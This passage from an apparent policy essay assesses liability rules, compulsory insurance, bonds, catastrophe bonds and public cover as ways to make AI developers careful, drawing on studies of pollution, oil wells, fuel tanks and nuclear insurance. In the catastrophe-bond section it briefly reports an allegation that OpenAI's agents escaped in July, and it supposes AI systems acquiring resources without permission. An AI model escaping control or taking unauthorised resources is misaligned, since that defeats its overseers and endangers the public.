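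*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) studies a sharper event, the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, at an average cost of about $43 million a site. Before the ruling, when the polluter was an insolvent subsidiary, federal courts in some regions made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court rejected both tests, and from then on a parent normally had to pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form. The ruling changed much less in the other regions, where courts already used a narrow test.

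Akey and Appel compared the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using plants that belonged to 6,953 parent companies. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection. In the five years after the ruling, those plants released 5% to 9% more toxic chemicals into the ground than the others. The estimates come from comparing plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, and all are statistically significant at the 1% level. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%.

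The firms were taking less care, which helps to explain the increase in pollution. The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their production processes to cut pollution, while output and employment hardly changed. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already close to insolvency. Plants without a parent company, which therefore gained nothing from the ruling, did not pollute more.

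The main weakness is that the ruling affected whole regions, and there are only eleven of them. Akey and Appel calculated their margins of error by region, which tends to make results look too certain when there are so few regions. The result held when any one region was dropped, so no event in a single region explains it. The factories also reported their own releases. Nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground, so the average increase comes from a minority of plants.

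An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but *Bestfoods* limited only the parent companies' liability. The subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose.

### When the cleanup comes before the lenders

Bankruptcy normally cancels old debts. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois ordered the successor of Apex Oil to clean up a site the company had contaminated before it went bankrupt in the 1980s. The hazardous waste law allowed the government to demand a cleanup but not money instead, so the court held that the duty wasn't a debt and had survived the bankruptcy. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the order the next year. Lenders to polluting firms now had to expect that a cleanup might use up money that would otherwise have repaid them.

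Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied firms that operated only in those three states and were therefore likely to file for bankruptcy there. According to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, these firms cut their on-site toxic releases by 12% to 30% after the ruling, mostly by disposing of waste more carefully. Many of their lenders also added stricter waste conditions to their loans.

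Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, looked for the same effect nationwide, using 5,575 plants owned by 563 public companies. They compared heavy and light emitters of the waste that the ruling covered. Among companies with above-average default risk, the heavy emitters began to pay higher interest, did more to prevent pollution and released less of the covered chemicals. Companies with little default risk showed no such change, and neither did releases of chemicals that the ruling did not cover. The companies that cut their emissions did not cut production, according to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022).

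If the ruling changed behaviour everywhere, firms outside the Seventh Circuit are not a clean comparison group, and Ohlrogge's estimate is probably too low. A nationwide effect would also leave Chen and colleagues with no unaffected region for comparison, so they have to rely on differences between types of company at the start of a severe recession.

The finance professor Laura Starks raised this objection when she discussed the second paper. Public companies' bankruptcy filings rose from 138 in 2008 to 210 in 2009, and that year the Obama administration began to enforce hazardous waste rules more strictly, which would have affected heavy emitters most. She also thought the measured fall in releases, about 19%, looked too large, and she counted only 55 Seventh Circuit firms in Ohlrogge's study. Comparison with chemicals that the ruling did not cover partly answers the objection, because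 a recession should have reduced releases of them too, but stricter enforcement of the hazardous waste rules might not have.

Better support comes from a change in the opposite direction in 1996, when Congress narrowed the circumstances in which a lender with collateral had to pay for a borrower's pollution. Lenders in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had been the most exposed. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* compares plants there with plants in the rest of the country. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, pollution and violations rose after the law, and efforts to prevent pollution fell. The 2008 recession can't explain this result, though something else that happened in those three states in 1996 might.

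Ohlrogge also followed about 350 firms through bankruptcy. As they approached it, their rate of excessive water pollution was 50% higher than before, and their rate of serious violations was 80% higher. After they filed, both rates fell back to their earlier levels and typically stayed there. He suggests this happened because control passed from owners with nothing left to lose to creditors who still had something at stake. However, the comparison doesn't rely on a change in the law, and filing for bankruptcy also gives a firm a pause on its debts. The firms may have polluted more before filing simply because they were too short of cash to maintain their equipment.

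Both explanations are reasons to worry about an AI developer in financial trouble. Its largest creditors would probably be its cloud and chip suppliers, and these studies don't show whether such creditors would monitor safety the way a bank monitors a borrower's waste.

### Texas makes oil producers arrange cover

An operator must plug an oil or gas well at the end of its life to prevent leaks. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000. A small operator could instead go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well.

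In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond, ranging from $25,000 for a firm with a handful of wells to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more. Most small firms bought the bond from an insurer for an annual premium. Insurers based the premium on the firm's ability to pay for damage and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the main study, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

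Each operator had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state's regulator assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule first applied to them, and those with early renewals closely resembled those with late ones. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. For the other outcomes, he compared the periods before and after the change.

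The estimates below come from Boomhower's online appendix, and the ranges follow from his standard errors. They are 95% ranges.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5.3 percentage points, from about 11% | 2.9 to 7.7 points |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing small firms | Down 67% | 33% to 100% |
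| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 22% | 1% to 38% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | Down 69% | 49% to 82% |

The result for firms leaving is very solid, but the one for violations barely rules out no change. Boomhower also checked his results against Louisiana, which had no such law. In that comparison, the fall in blowouts shrinks to 51%, with a range from about 5% to 97%, so the direction of the effect is the same but its size is very uncertain.

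The timing also makes it less certain that the bond requirement caused the improvement. Boomhower measures the change in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, but no firm needed a bond until the following March. Operators may have started to behave better because they knew that insurers would soon look at their records. Some other change in 2001 could also have caused the improvement. Boomhower checked all the rules that the regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found that most of them concerned paperwork.

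### Weak firms leaving and other firms taking more care

These improvements may have come from badly run firms leaving the industry and passing their wells to better-run firms, or from the remaining firms taking more care.

In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left, compared with 10% to 17% a year over the previous four years. These firms had revenue below about $27,000 a year. Among the largest fifth, 7% left, about the same as the year before. The smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases to other firms that year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the share transferred rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

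Departures probably don't explain most of the fall in violations, though. The extra transfers covered only about 1.6% of the state's leases, and small firms broke the water rules about three times as often as the average operator. Even if none of the transferred leases had another violation, the total would have dropped by roughly 5%, while Boomhower's lease-weighted estimate is a 25% drop. This rough calculation leaves out leases that small firms shut down, and the firms that left may have been much worse than other small firms. But it suggests that many operators who stayed became more careful.

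In an industry of a few very large developers, a bond requirement would have to improve safety mainly by making developers more careful, rather than by driving some out. Texas gained from departures because thousands of other operators could take over the wells, and the larger ones were safer on average. If a bond drove out one of the five leading AI developers, its customers would move to the other four, which might be no more careful. The largest developers would be unlikely to leave anyway. Departures might matter more among smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, but a departing developer could not take back models it had already published for anyone to download.

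The Texas evidence on care, however, comes mainly from firms for which $25,000 was a lot of money. The largest fifth of operators left slightly fewer orphan wells after the change, but the difference could easily be chance. These operators could already afford to plug their wells before the law, so the bond put little extra at risk. A bond of a few hundred million dollars would have as little effect on a developer with $200 billion in cash.

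The rule also didn't stop firms from shedding their obligations. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Wells that earn little are sold especially often, and tend to go to firms with less revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them.

The sold wells have similar output but are plugged less, which fits better with richer companies passing cleanup costs to poorer ones than with small firms having lower costs and keeping old wells profitable for longer. If lower costs were the explanation, the sold wells should produce more over time. Sellers choose which wells to sell, so some of the difference may come from the wells themselves.

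The bonds that states require are also much too small. According to the news site Capital & Main, the money set aside to clean up US wells covers less than 2% of a projected cost of $151.3 billion. A bond can improve behaviour somewhat, as it seems to have done in Texas, and still leave taxpayers with nearly the whole cleanup bill.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

In the late 1980s, the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to prove they could pay for a leak. The usual minimum was $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it cheaply. Such funds typically charged about $100 a tank each year, according to a 2009 draft by Yin, Kunreuther and White. The fee was the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new one with double walls, and a tax on petrol paid for most of the leaks.

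By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to save its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were more likely to leak.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed individual stations over 14 years and compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other states, mainly because owners closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at $125,000 a leak.

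It is often hard to tell whether insurance changes people's behaviour or whether careful people choose different cover. Here the owners had no real choice, because the public fund was so cheap that almost everyone joined where one existed, and nobody in Michigan could join once it had closed. Michigan also expected a larger leak problem than other states when it made the change, so an improvement already under way is an unlikely explanation.

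But only one state made the switch, and the data cover only reported leaks. Private insurance gives an owner a reason to hide a small leak, since a claim could raise the premium, though the federal penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report should have discouraged that. Owners who knew the public fund was about to close may also have hurried to report old leaks while it could still pay, leaving fewer to find later.

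Michigan's owners were insured both before and after the change, so the study compares two kinds of insurance and doesn't show whether insurance is better than none. Flat-fee insurance can be worse than none, because the owner doesn't pay for a leak and isn't charged more for being likely to have one. Boomhower's study is closer to the situation of AI developers, which currently have little insurance, but it measures how a bond affected firms a millionth of their size.

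### Would the results hold for AI developers?

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2010 that about 6,300 new tank leaks occurred in the United States each year. By contrast, if each of five AI developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in any year, the industry would average one every 20 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that cut accidents by 20%, a researcher would need about 350 accidents from before the change and 280 from after it. At that rate, the first 350 would take 7,000 years to occur. An insurer trying to learn from its own claims would have the same difficulty.

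The Michigan result could carry over fairly well to smaller AI accidents. Customers' agents delete files and chatbots give bad advice often enough for insurers to build up a record.

**Insurers' data.** An insurer can ask about a fuel tank's age, material and distance from groundwater, but nobody has an equivalent list for a frontier model. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks this problem is exaggerated, because insurers can cheaply test a live AI system by trying to make it misbehave, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. He is more concerned about how fast AI changes. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem, and some now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire.

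Trout also argues that insurers can price rare disasters with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which he says proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. The example is encouraging, but reactors built in the 1970s ran for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within months.

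**Number of firms.** Boomhower's data include 8,235 producers, so an insurer could compare each one with hundreds like it, or refuse the worst. With five developers, every client is a special case, and the insurer would lose a fifth of its business if one left. A developer with $200 billion in cash may also decide it doesn't need an insurer. Trout expects large AI companies to insure themselves through captive insurers that they own if outside cover is scarce or expensive, which would remove the independent check an outside insurer provides.

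The findings on avoidance transfer more easily to AI, because they don't depend on how many firms there are or how often accidents happen. Any developer can create a subsidiary to run a risky service, or license a model to a start-up that has almost no money. *Bestfoods* suggests that companies take less care when they can keep a subsidiary's liabilities away from the parent. The oil well sales suggest that the riskiest assets may end up with the owners least able to pay.

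**Visibility of care.** An inspector can see whether an operator has plugged a well, but an AI developer's care is only partly visible. An insurer can check security controls and test results, but a test may miss the behaviour that matters, and the insurer might not learn that staff had rushed it. Because a bond or policy rewards what the insurer can check, the developer may spend more on that and less on other precautions.

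Insurance can even reduce how much a firm learns from an incident. Trout reports that after cyberattacks, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from claims but made it harder for the client to prevent another attack.

The average tank leak cost an eighth of the $1 million minimum cover, but an AI catastrophe would cost more than its insurance covered. Trout thinks insurers might cover $20 billion for one company, which is 16% of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and 4% of the hypothetical $500 billion accident.

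He argues that insurers could do the most good where losses are rare and huge, because they cannot spread such losses over many clients and can protect themselves only by making the client safer. He credits insurers with part of the large fall in serious incidents at American nuclear plants. But there is no comparison group, and government inspectors were in the same plants throughout.

The size of the cover also limits how much an insurer would spend on safety. In the $500 billion accident example, the $3 billion programme cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%. This reduces the expected losses of an uninsured developer with $200 billion in assets by only $1.6 billion. With $20 billion of cover, the developer and its insurer together save $1.76 billion, which is still less than the programme costs, so neither has a financial reason to insist on it. The cover would change the decision only for a programme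 that cut the risk by the same amount and cost between $1.6 billion and $1.76 billion.

That calculation assumes that the developer takes a 1% risk seriously. If the founder treats that risk as zero, the insurer may be the only party that does not, and insurance could matter more than the $160 million difference suggests. But an insurer with $20 billion at stake would still gain only $160 million from the programme, so it would cut premiums by at most that amount to persuade the founder to spend $3 billion.

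## Compulsory insurance, bonds and public cover

An insurer with only $20 billion of cover at stake has little reason to make a developer spend $3 billion on safety. A legislature could require far more cover, make developers deposit money in advance, or have the government insure them. All three can leave more money for victims in case B. Whether they also make the developer more careful depends mostly on whether whoever would lose the money can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

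### Insuring the whole $500 billion

In the $500 billion example, a developer with $200 billion in assets skips a $3 billion programme that would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the law lets it operate only if it insures the entire harm. An insurer with no costs beyond claims and no profit would charge the expected loss, known as the fair premium, which is $5 billion without the programme and $1 billion with it. If the insurer can check whether the programme is running, the developer saves $4 billion in premiums by spending $3 billion, so it runs the programme.

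If the insurer can't check whether the developer runs the programme, it charges the same premium either way. The developer would spend $3 billion and save nothing, so it skips the programme, and an insurer that expects this charges $5 billion. The developer is now less careful than it was without insurance, an effect called moral hazard. Uninsured, it would have bought a $1 billion programme that cut the risk by the same amount, because that would have reduced its own expected loss by $1.6 billion. Once fully insured, it has no loss of its own to reduce, so it would skip that programme too.

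Insurance weakens deterrence much less if the developer insures only the $300 billion it couldn't pay itself. It then keeps nearly all of its own $200 billion at stake and would still buy the $1 billion programme, even if the insurer couldn't tell whether it had. The table gives the developer's expected costs, including the premium and the $3 billion programme.

| Cover | Without the programme | With the programme | Does the developer buy it? |
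|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2bn | $3.4bn | No |
| $500bn, insurer sees care | $5bn | $4bn | Yes |
| $500bn, insurer can't see care | $5bn | $8bn | No |
| $300bn, insurer sees care | $5bn | $4bn | Yes |
| $300bn, insurer can't see care | $5bn | $6.4bn | No |

Even a blind insurer improves the decision whether to launch. An uninsured developer launches any product that would earn more than $2 billion, while an insured one launches only if the product would earn at least $4 billion or $5 billion. But a blind insurer also stops some worthwhile products. A product that would earn $4.5 billion is worth launching with the programme, which cuts the total cost to society to $4 billion, but the developer would not launch it because it would have to pay at least $5 billion.

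Insurance also helps with precautions that limit damage. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that firms neglect these precautions when they cannot pay for the harm. A $1 billion shutdown system that limits the accident to $300 billion would leave the insurer paying $100 billion instead of $300 billion. If the insurer can see the system, the fair premium falls from $3 billion to $1 billion, and the developer builds the system because it saves more than it costs.

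### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A simpler rule would let a firm operate only if it had a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules. An asset minimum keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would take the least care. But it doesn't make the remaining firms more careful, and it keeps out some firms whose activity was worth the risk. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is therefore always below the harm. A firm with $490 billion takes almost the right amount of care against a $500 billion accident, so excluding it would lose a useful business and prevent very little harm.

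Shavell proved that when insurers can observe how much care people take, the best insurance requirement works better than the best minimum asset requirement. The proof takes any asset minimum and sets the required cover so that its premium equals that minimum. The insurance requirement excludes the same people, but those with assets just above the minimum now pay premiums for a risk they used to ignore, so they take more care.

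Where insurers can't observe how much care someone takes, either rule can be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does $100 of harm, and $2.49 worth of care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50 takes that care because it saves $2.50 in expected losses. If the law requires $87 of assets and cover combined, this person has to buy about $41 of cover for a premium of about $4. That leaves about $46 to lose, so care saves only about $2.30 and the person no longer takes it. The effect would be much smaller for the $200 billion developer, which would still have $197 billion to lose after paying a $3 billion premium.

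Shavell modelled individuals but noted two differences for firms. A firm can borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so full compulsory cover won't shut out a worthwhile business, and it is the best rule if insurers can observe how much care the firm takes. But insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. That exception fits a bank buying a coding agent, but not a city that loses its electricity or a child who can't judge a chatbot's risks.

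Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* changes the model so that care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability. It finds that banning everyone who couldn't pay in full could be best. For harm on the scale of a $16 trillion pandemic, that would mean banning every developer. Strict liability would make a firm buy the $3 billion programme if it had $375 billion in cash, but requiring even that much would exclude both Anthropic and Alphabet.

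### When insurers make firms safer

Trout (2025) collected cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. He concluded that insurers help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders.

Insurers also need a reason to work on reducing risk. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers also do better. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers reactor owners, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Mutual insurers, which are owned by the firms they insure, have the best record, partly because members watch one another. Competition can weaken these efforts, because an insurer that pays for safety research may lose clients to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

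The liability rule also affects whether insurers make their clients safer. Insurers can reduce payouts by improving safety or by hiring lawyers to contest claims, and clear strict liability makes spending on lawyers less worthwhile. Under negligence, a single insurer might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Most insurers fail to prevent harms that take decades to surface, like those from asbestos, because they can't adjust premiums for conduct that nobody yet knows is dangerous.

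Trout used these findings to compare two possible laws.

| | The law Trout warns against | The law he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Risks | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude |
| Cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Insurer | Any, including the developer's own captive | An outside insurer with a high credit rating |
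| Expected result | Crude prices and little change in conduct | One specialist insurer that studies the risk |

Insurers willing to sell the second kind of policy are hard to find. From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and expects little to be available much beyond $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers cover them through a compulsory pool if they refuse. He would also bar captive insurers, because they do not restrain their owners. That is stricter than the nuclear statute (as reproduced by OpenJurist), which accepts self-insurance as one way to provide the first layer of cover.

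A mutual might also reduce the antitrust risk developers face when they agree to slow down. Trout (2026) argues that federal law already shields insurers from much of antitrust law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. If he is right, a mutual's members could accept common safety conditions with less legal risk than under a private deal.

Premiums alone would have even less effect at $2 billion of cover than at $20 billion, because the insurer would gain only $16 million from the $3 billion programme. A profit-seeking insurer would earn more by letting the developer skip it in return for a larger premium. The power to refuse cover is much stronger, because under a mandate a developer without cover can't operate. For that power to be effective, the law would have to stop the insurer from waiving safety conditions for money, or the insurer would have to be a mutual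 whose members wanted the conditions enforced on their rivals.

### Moral hazard and thin data

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that reward safety. They note that cyber insurers have struggled to tell safe clients from risky ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers see AI risks as too broad, diverse and obscure to price correctly.

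Trout concedes much of this but replies that insurers can set conditions as well as prices, as cyber insurers do when they require clients to use more than a password to log in. Even a crude premium based on the size of the business would make riskier expansion more expensive. In the $500 billion example, that premium corresponds to one of the rows where the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is. The developer thinks harder about launching but still skips the programme. Conditions could do better, but only if the insurer knows which precautions work and can check that the developer takes them.

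Car insurance provides some evidence of moral hazard. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that traffic death rates rose when states raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy. This was not an experiment, and something else about the states that raised their minimums could explain part of the link. Car insurers also have millions of clients and monitor most of them very little, whereas a $2 billion policy for one developer would justify much closer supervision. Trout reports a similar contrast for pollution, where insurance has sometimes coincided with more small, frequent releases but appears to have reduced large ones.

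Thin data is a greater worry for catastrophes. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then withdrew, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. If AI insurers did the same, compulsory insurance would halt every developer unless the government stepped in. Trout treats that as a policy failure, but someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to develop might call it the right outcome, since private insurers would have assessed the risk and refused to bear it.

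### Deposits and guarantees

A developer could instead deposit its own money with the government or a trustee and lose it if it caused harm. This creates no moral hazard, because the developer bears the loss itself. The deposit also stops the owners from withdrawing the money, as the Sacklers did, or spending it on computing before anyone sues.

But a deposit doesn't by itself increase what the developer has to lose. If the developer with $200 billion moves $100 billion into a bond, it still has $200 billion at stake and still skips the programme. The victims gain because the developer's other creditors can't reach the bond, just as they couldn't reach a protected captive.

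Deposits are also an expensive way to cover rare harms. If the developer could earn 15% a year by investing in its business and the deposit earns 4%, tying up $100 billion costs it $11 billion a year. That is more than twice the $5 billion fair premium for insuring against a 1% annual risk of the entire $500 billion harm.

A surety bond costs less up front. A surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay if the developer doesn't, and can then demand the money back from the developer. The developer pays only a fee unless the surety asks for collateral. Because the developer remains liable, moral hazard is weaker than with ordinary insurance. A surety loses money mainly when its client goes bankrupt, so it has good reason to monitor the client's finances, and also its safety if an accident could ruin the client. But a surety would be no more willing than an insurer to guarantee hundreds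 of billions of dollars.

A bond can be much smaller if the developer forfeits it for neglecting a precaution, before any accident. Texas well bonds work partly this way, since an operator can lose its bond by failing to plug a well. In the $500 billion example, skipping the programme saves the developer a net $1.4 billion. If inspectors were certain to catch this, a bond of just over $1.4 billion would deter it. If they caught it half the time, the bond would have to be just over $2.8 billion. Both sums are far smaller than the $375 billion that the developer would need to have at stake in an accident. However, someone must be able to define the right precaution and inspect it, and a government that could do so might simply require the precaution and impose fines. The bond's advantage over a fine is that the money is still available if the developer runs out of cash.

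### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sometimes pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. A company created for the purpose would sell the bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, the company would use some or all of the proceeds to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

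The definition of a catastrophe, known as the trigger, determines how quickly victims are paid. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, is faster, but the payment may not match the harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. The proposal suggests combining triggers so that an event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. An event trigger works only if someone notices and reports the event, and the non-profit groups suing OpenAI allege that the company took days to notice its agents' escape in July.

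The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an additional return of four to six times that, for a total coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

An independent safety rating would raise or lower each developer's coupon. But a developer that pays $10 million a year can't save more than $10 million a year by becoming safer, which is too little to justify a $3 billion safety programme. Investors might also demand more than 14%, because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. The proposal suggests that they could bet against those shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was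 greater than developers had assumed.

The proposal expects some developers to buy cover voluntarily, but Shavell's 2005 model gives a reason to doubt that they would. Once harm exceeds a firm's assets, extra cover helps the victims, not the firm, so the firm would be paying to cover a debt it would never have had to meet. A law would probably have to require the bonds.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

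In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover an unlimited loss. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. Reactor owners bear all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most legal defences. In return, the law limits what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers of funding for an accident at one large reactor.

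| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500m |
| Charge after the accident, up to $158m for each of 95 reactors | All reactor owners | About $15.0bn |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | All reactor owners | About $0.8bn |
| Anything above the total of about $16.3bn | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

Reactor owners don't have to set aside money for the second layer in advance, which saves them the cost of a deposit. But the law limits each reactor's charge to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The government covers part of the loss for small reactors, and it covers up to $16.6 billion for the companies that run government nuclear facilities.

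The first layer has worked well. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last case did not end until 2003. No accident has yet reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well owners would pay into it.

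The Price-Anderson pool gives a reactor owner only a weak financial incentive for care. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the owner responsible would contribute $100 million to the pool, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The average premium for a site with one reactor is $1.1 million a year, so a discount for safety can't be worth much either. Owners have other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys an expensive plant, whereas an AI developer's model would still work after shutting down a power grid. Spreading the charge does give other owners a reason to watch a careless one, and a similar pool could raise a lot of money from AI developers. Five developers would need to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion.

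### Do caps and public money subsidise risk?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents, which lowers their insurance bills and makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors.

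Supporters reply that the Act has given victims a secure source of money at little cost to the taxpayer. Without it, victims might face a bankrupt utility and years of lawsuits. Trout adds that the government is the insurer of last resort with or without a law, because it can't credibly promise to refuse disaster relief or to let a critical industry collapse. An explicit scheme at least lets the government charge for the cover and set conditions.

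Both sides can be right, depending on how the cap compares with what the firm could pay. A cap of $16.3 billion combined with a pool helps the victims of a small company that owns almost nothing. For the developer with $200 billion, the $3 billion programme saves $1.6 billion without the cap but would save only about $130 million with it. A cap as large as the nuclear industry's would therefore remove more than 90% of the incentive that liability now gives a rich developer.

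Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because safety spending probably stops responding to damages beyond some level. In Shavell's model, safety spending keeps responding until the firm has the full $500 billion at stake. Trout bases his view on how managers behave, and it fits his guess that Altman and Musk would hardly notice a requirement to hold $80 billion. But his view is also a guess, and a developer lobbying for a cap would have an interest in agreeing with it.

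### A government insurer that charges for risk

Price-Anderson used to charge reactor owners a fee for government cover, calculated as the plant's maximum power times a fixed rate. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that this gave owners no reason to reduce risk except by limiting the plant's size. Michigan's flat-rate fund for fuel tanks had the same defect.

His alternative for AI is compulsory government cover, with a fee based on estimated risk for each training run above a certain amount of computing. If experts put the chance of the $500 billion accident at 1%, a fair fee would be $5 billion. If the $3 billion programme convinced them that the chance was 0.2%, the fee would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would buy the programme because the $4 billion saving exceeds its cost.

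Officials know less about the models than the developers do, so Trout would get the estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would give their own answers and predict how others would answer. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to be honest do best by being honest. A developer would still want to understate its risk, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. He would fine collusion heavily and reward people who report it.

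The survey might still fail to reward care. Outside experts can estimate how dangerous a model of a given size is likely to be, but they may not know whether one developer's staff skipped a test. If a developer's fee doesn't fall when it takes more care, the government is in the same position as an insurer that can't observe how careful its clients are.

The fee for public cover has two advantages over damages. First, even a founder who ignores a 1% risk has to take a $5 billion bill into account. Second, because the government collects it before any harm occurs, the fee can influence the developer even when the harm would be too large for anyone, including the government, to pay for. In that case the fee is a tax on risk, and the promise to compensate victims means little.

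Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual version, four developers giving $1 million each would attract $12 million of public money, while one developer giving $4 million would attract none. The public contribution makes up for each developer paying for research that also helps its rivals.

### What laws and bills require

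No American law appears to require frontier developers to hold insurance or post a bond against harm to the public. The nearest rule is California's requirement that companies testing driverless cars prove they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a surety bond or their own assets. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and it limits financial penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note.

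Lawmakers' main proposals in 2026 concerned liability and oversight, and none appears to name a sum that a developer must hold in advance.

- U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
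- Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable, as the law does with blasting.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who would pay.

In the $500 billion example, a developer under strict liability without insurance would buy the programme only if it had at least $375 billion at stake. A developer with $200 billion would therefore need another $175 billion of cover from an insurer that could observe how much care it took. The available precedents and proposals involve far smaller amounts.

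| Source of cover | Amount | Share of the $175bn gap |
|---|---|---|
| American law on frontier AI | Apparently none | 0% |
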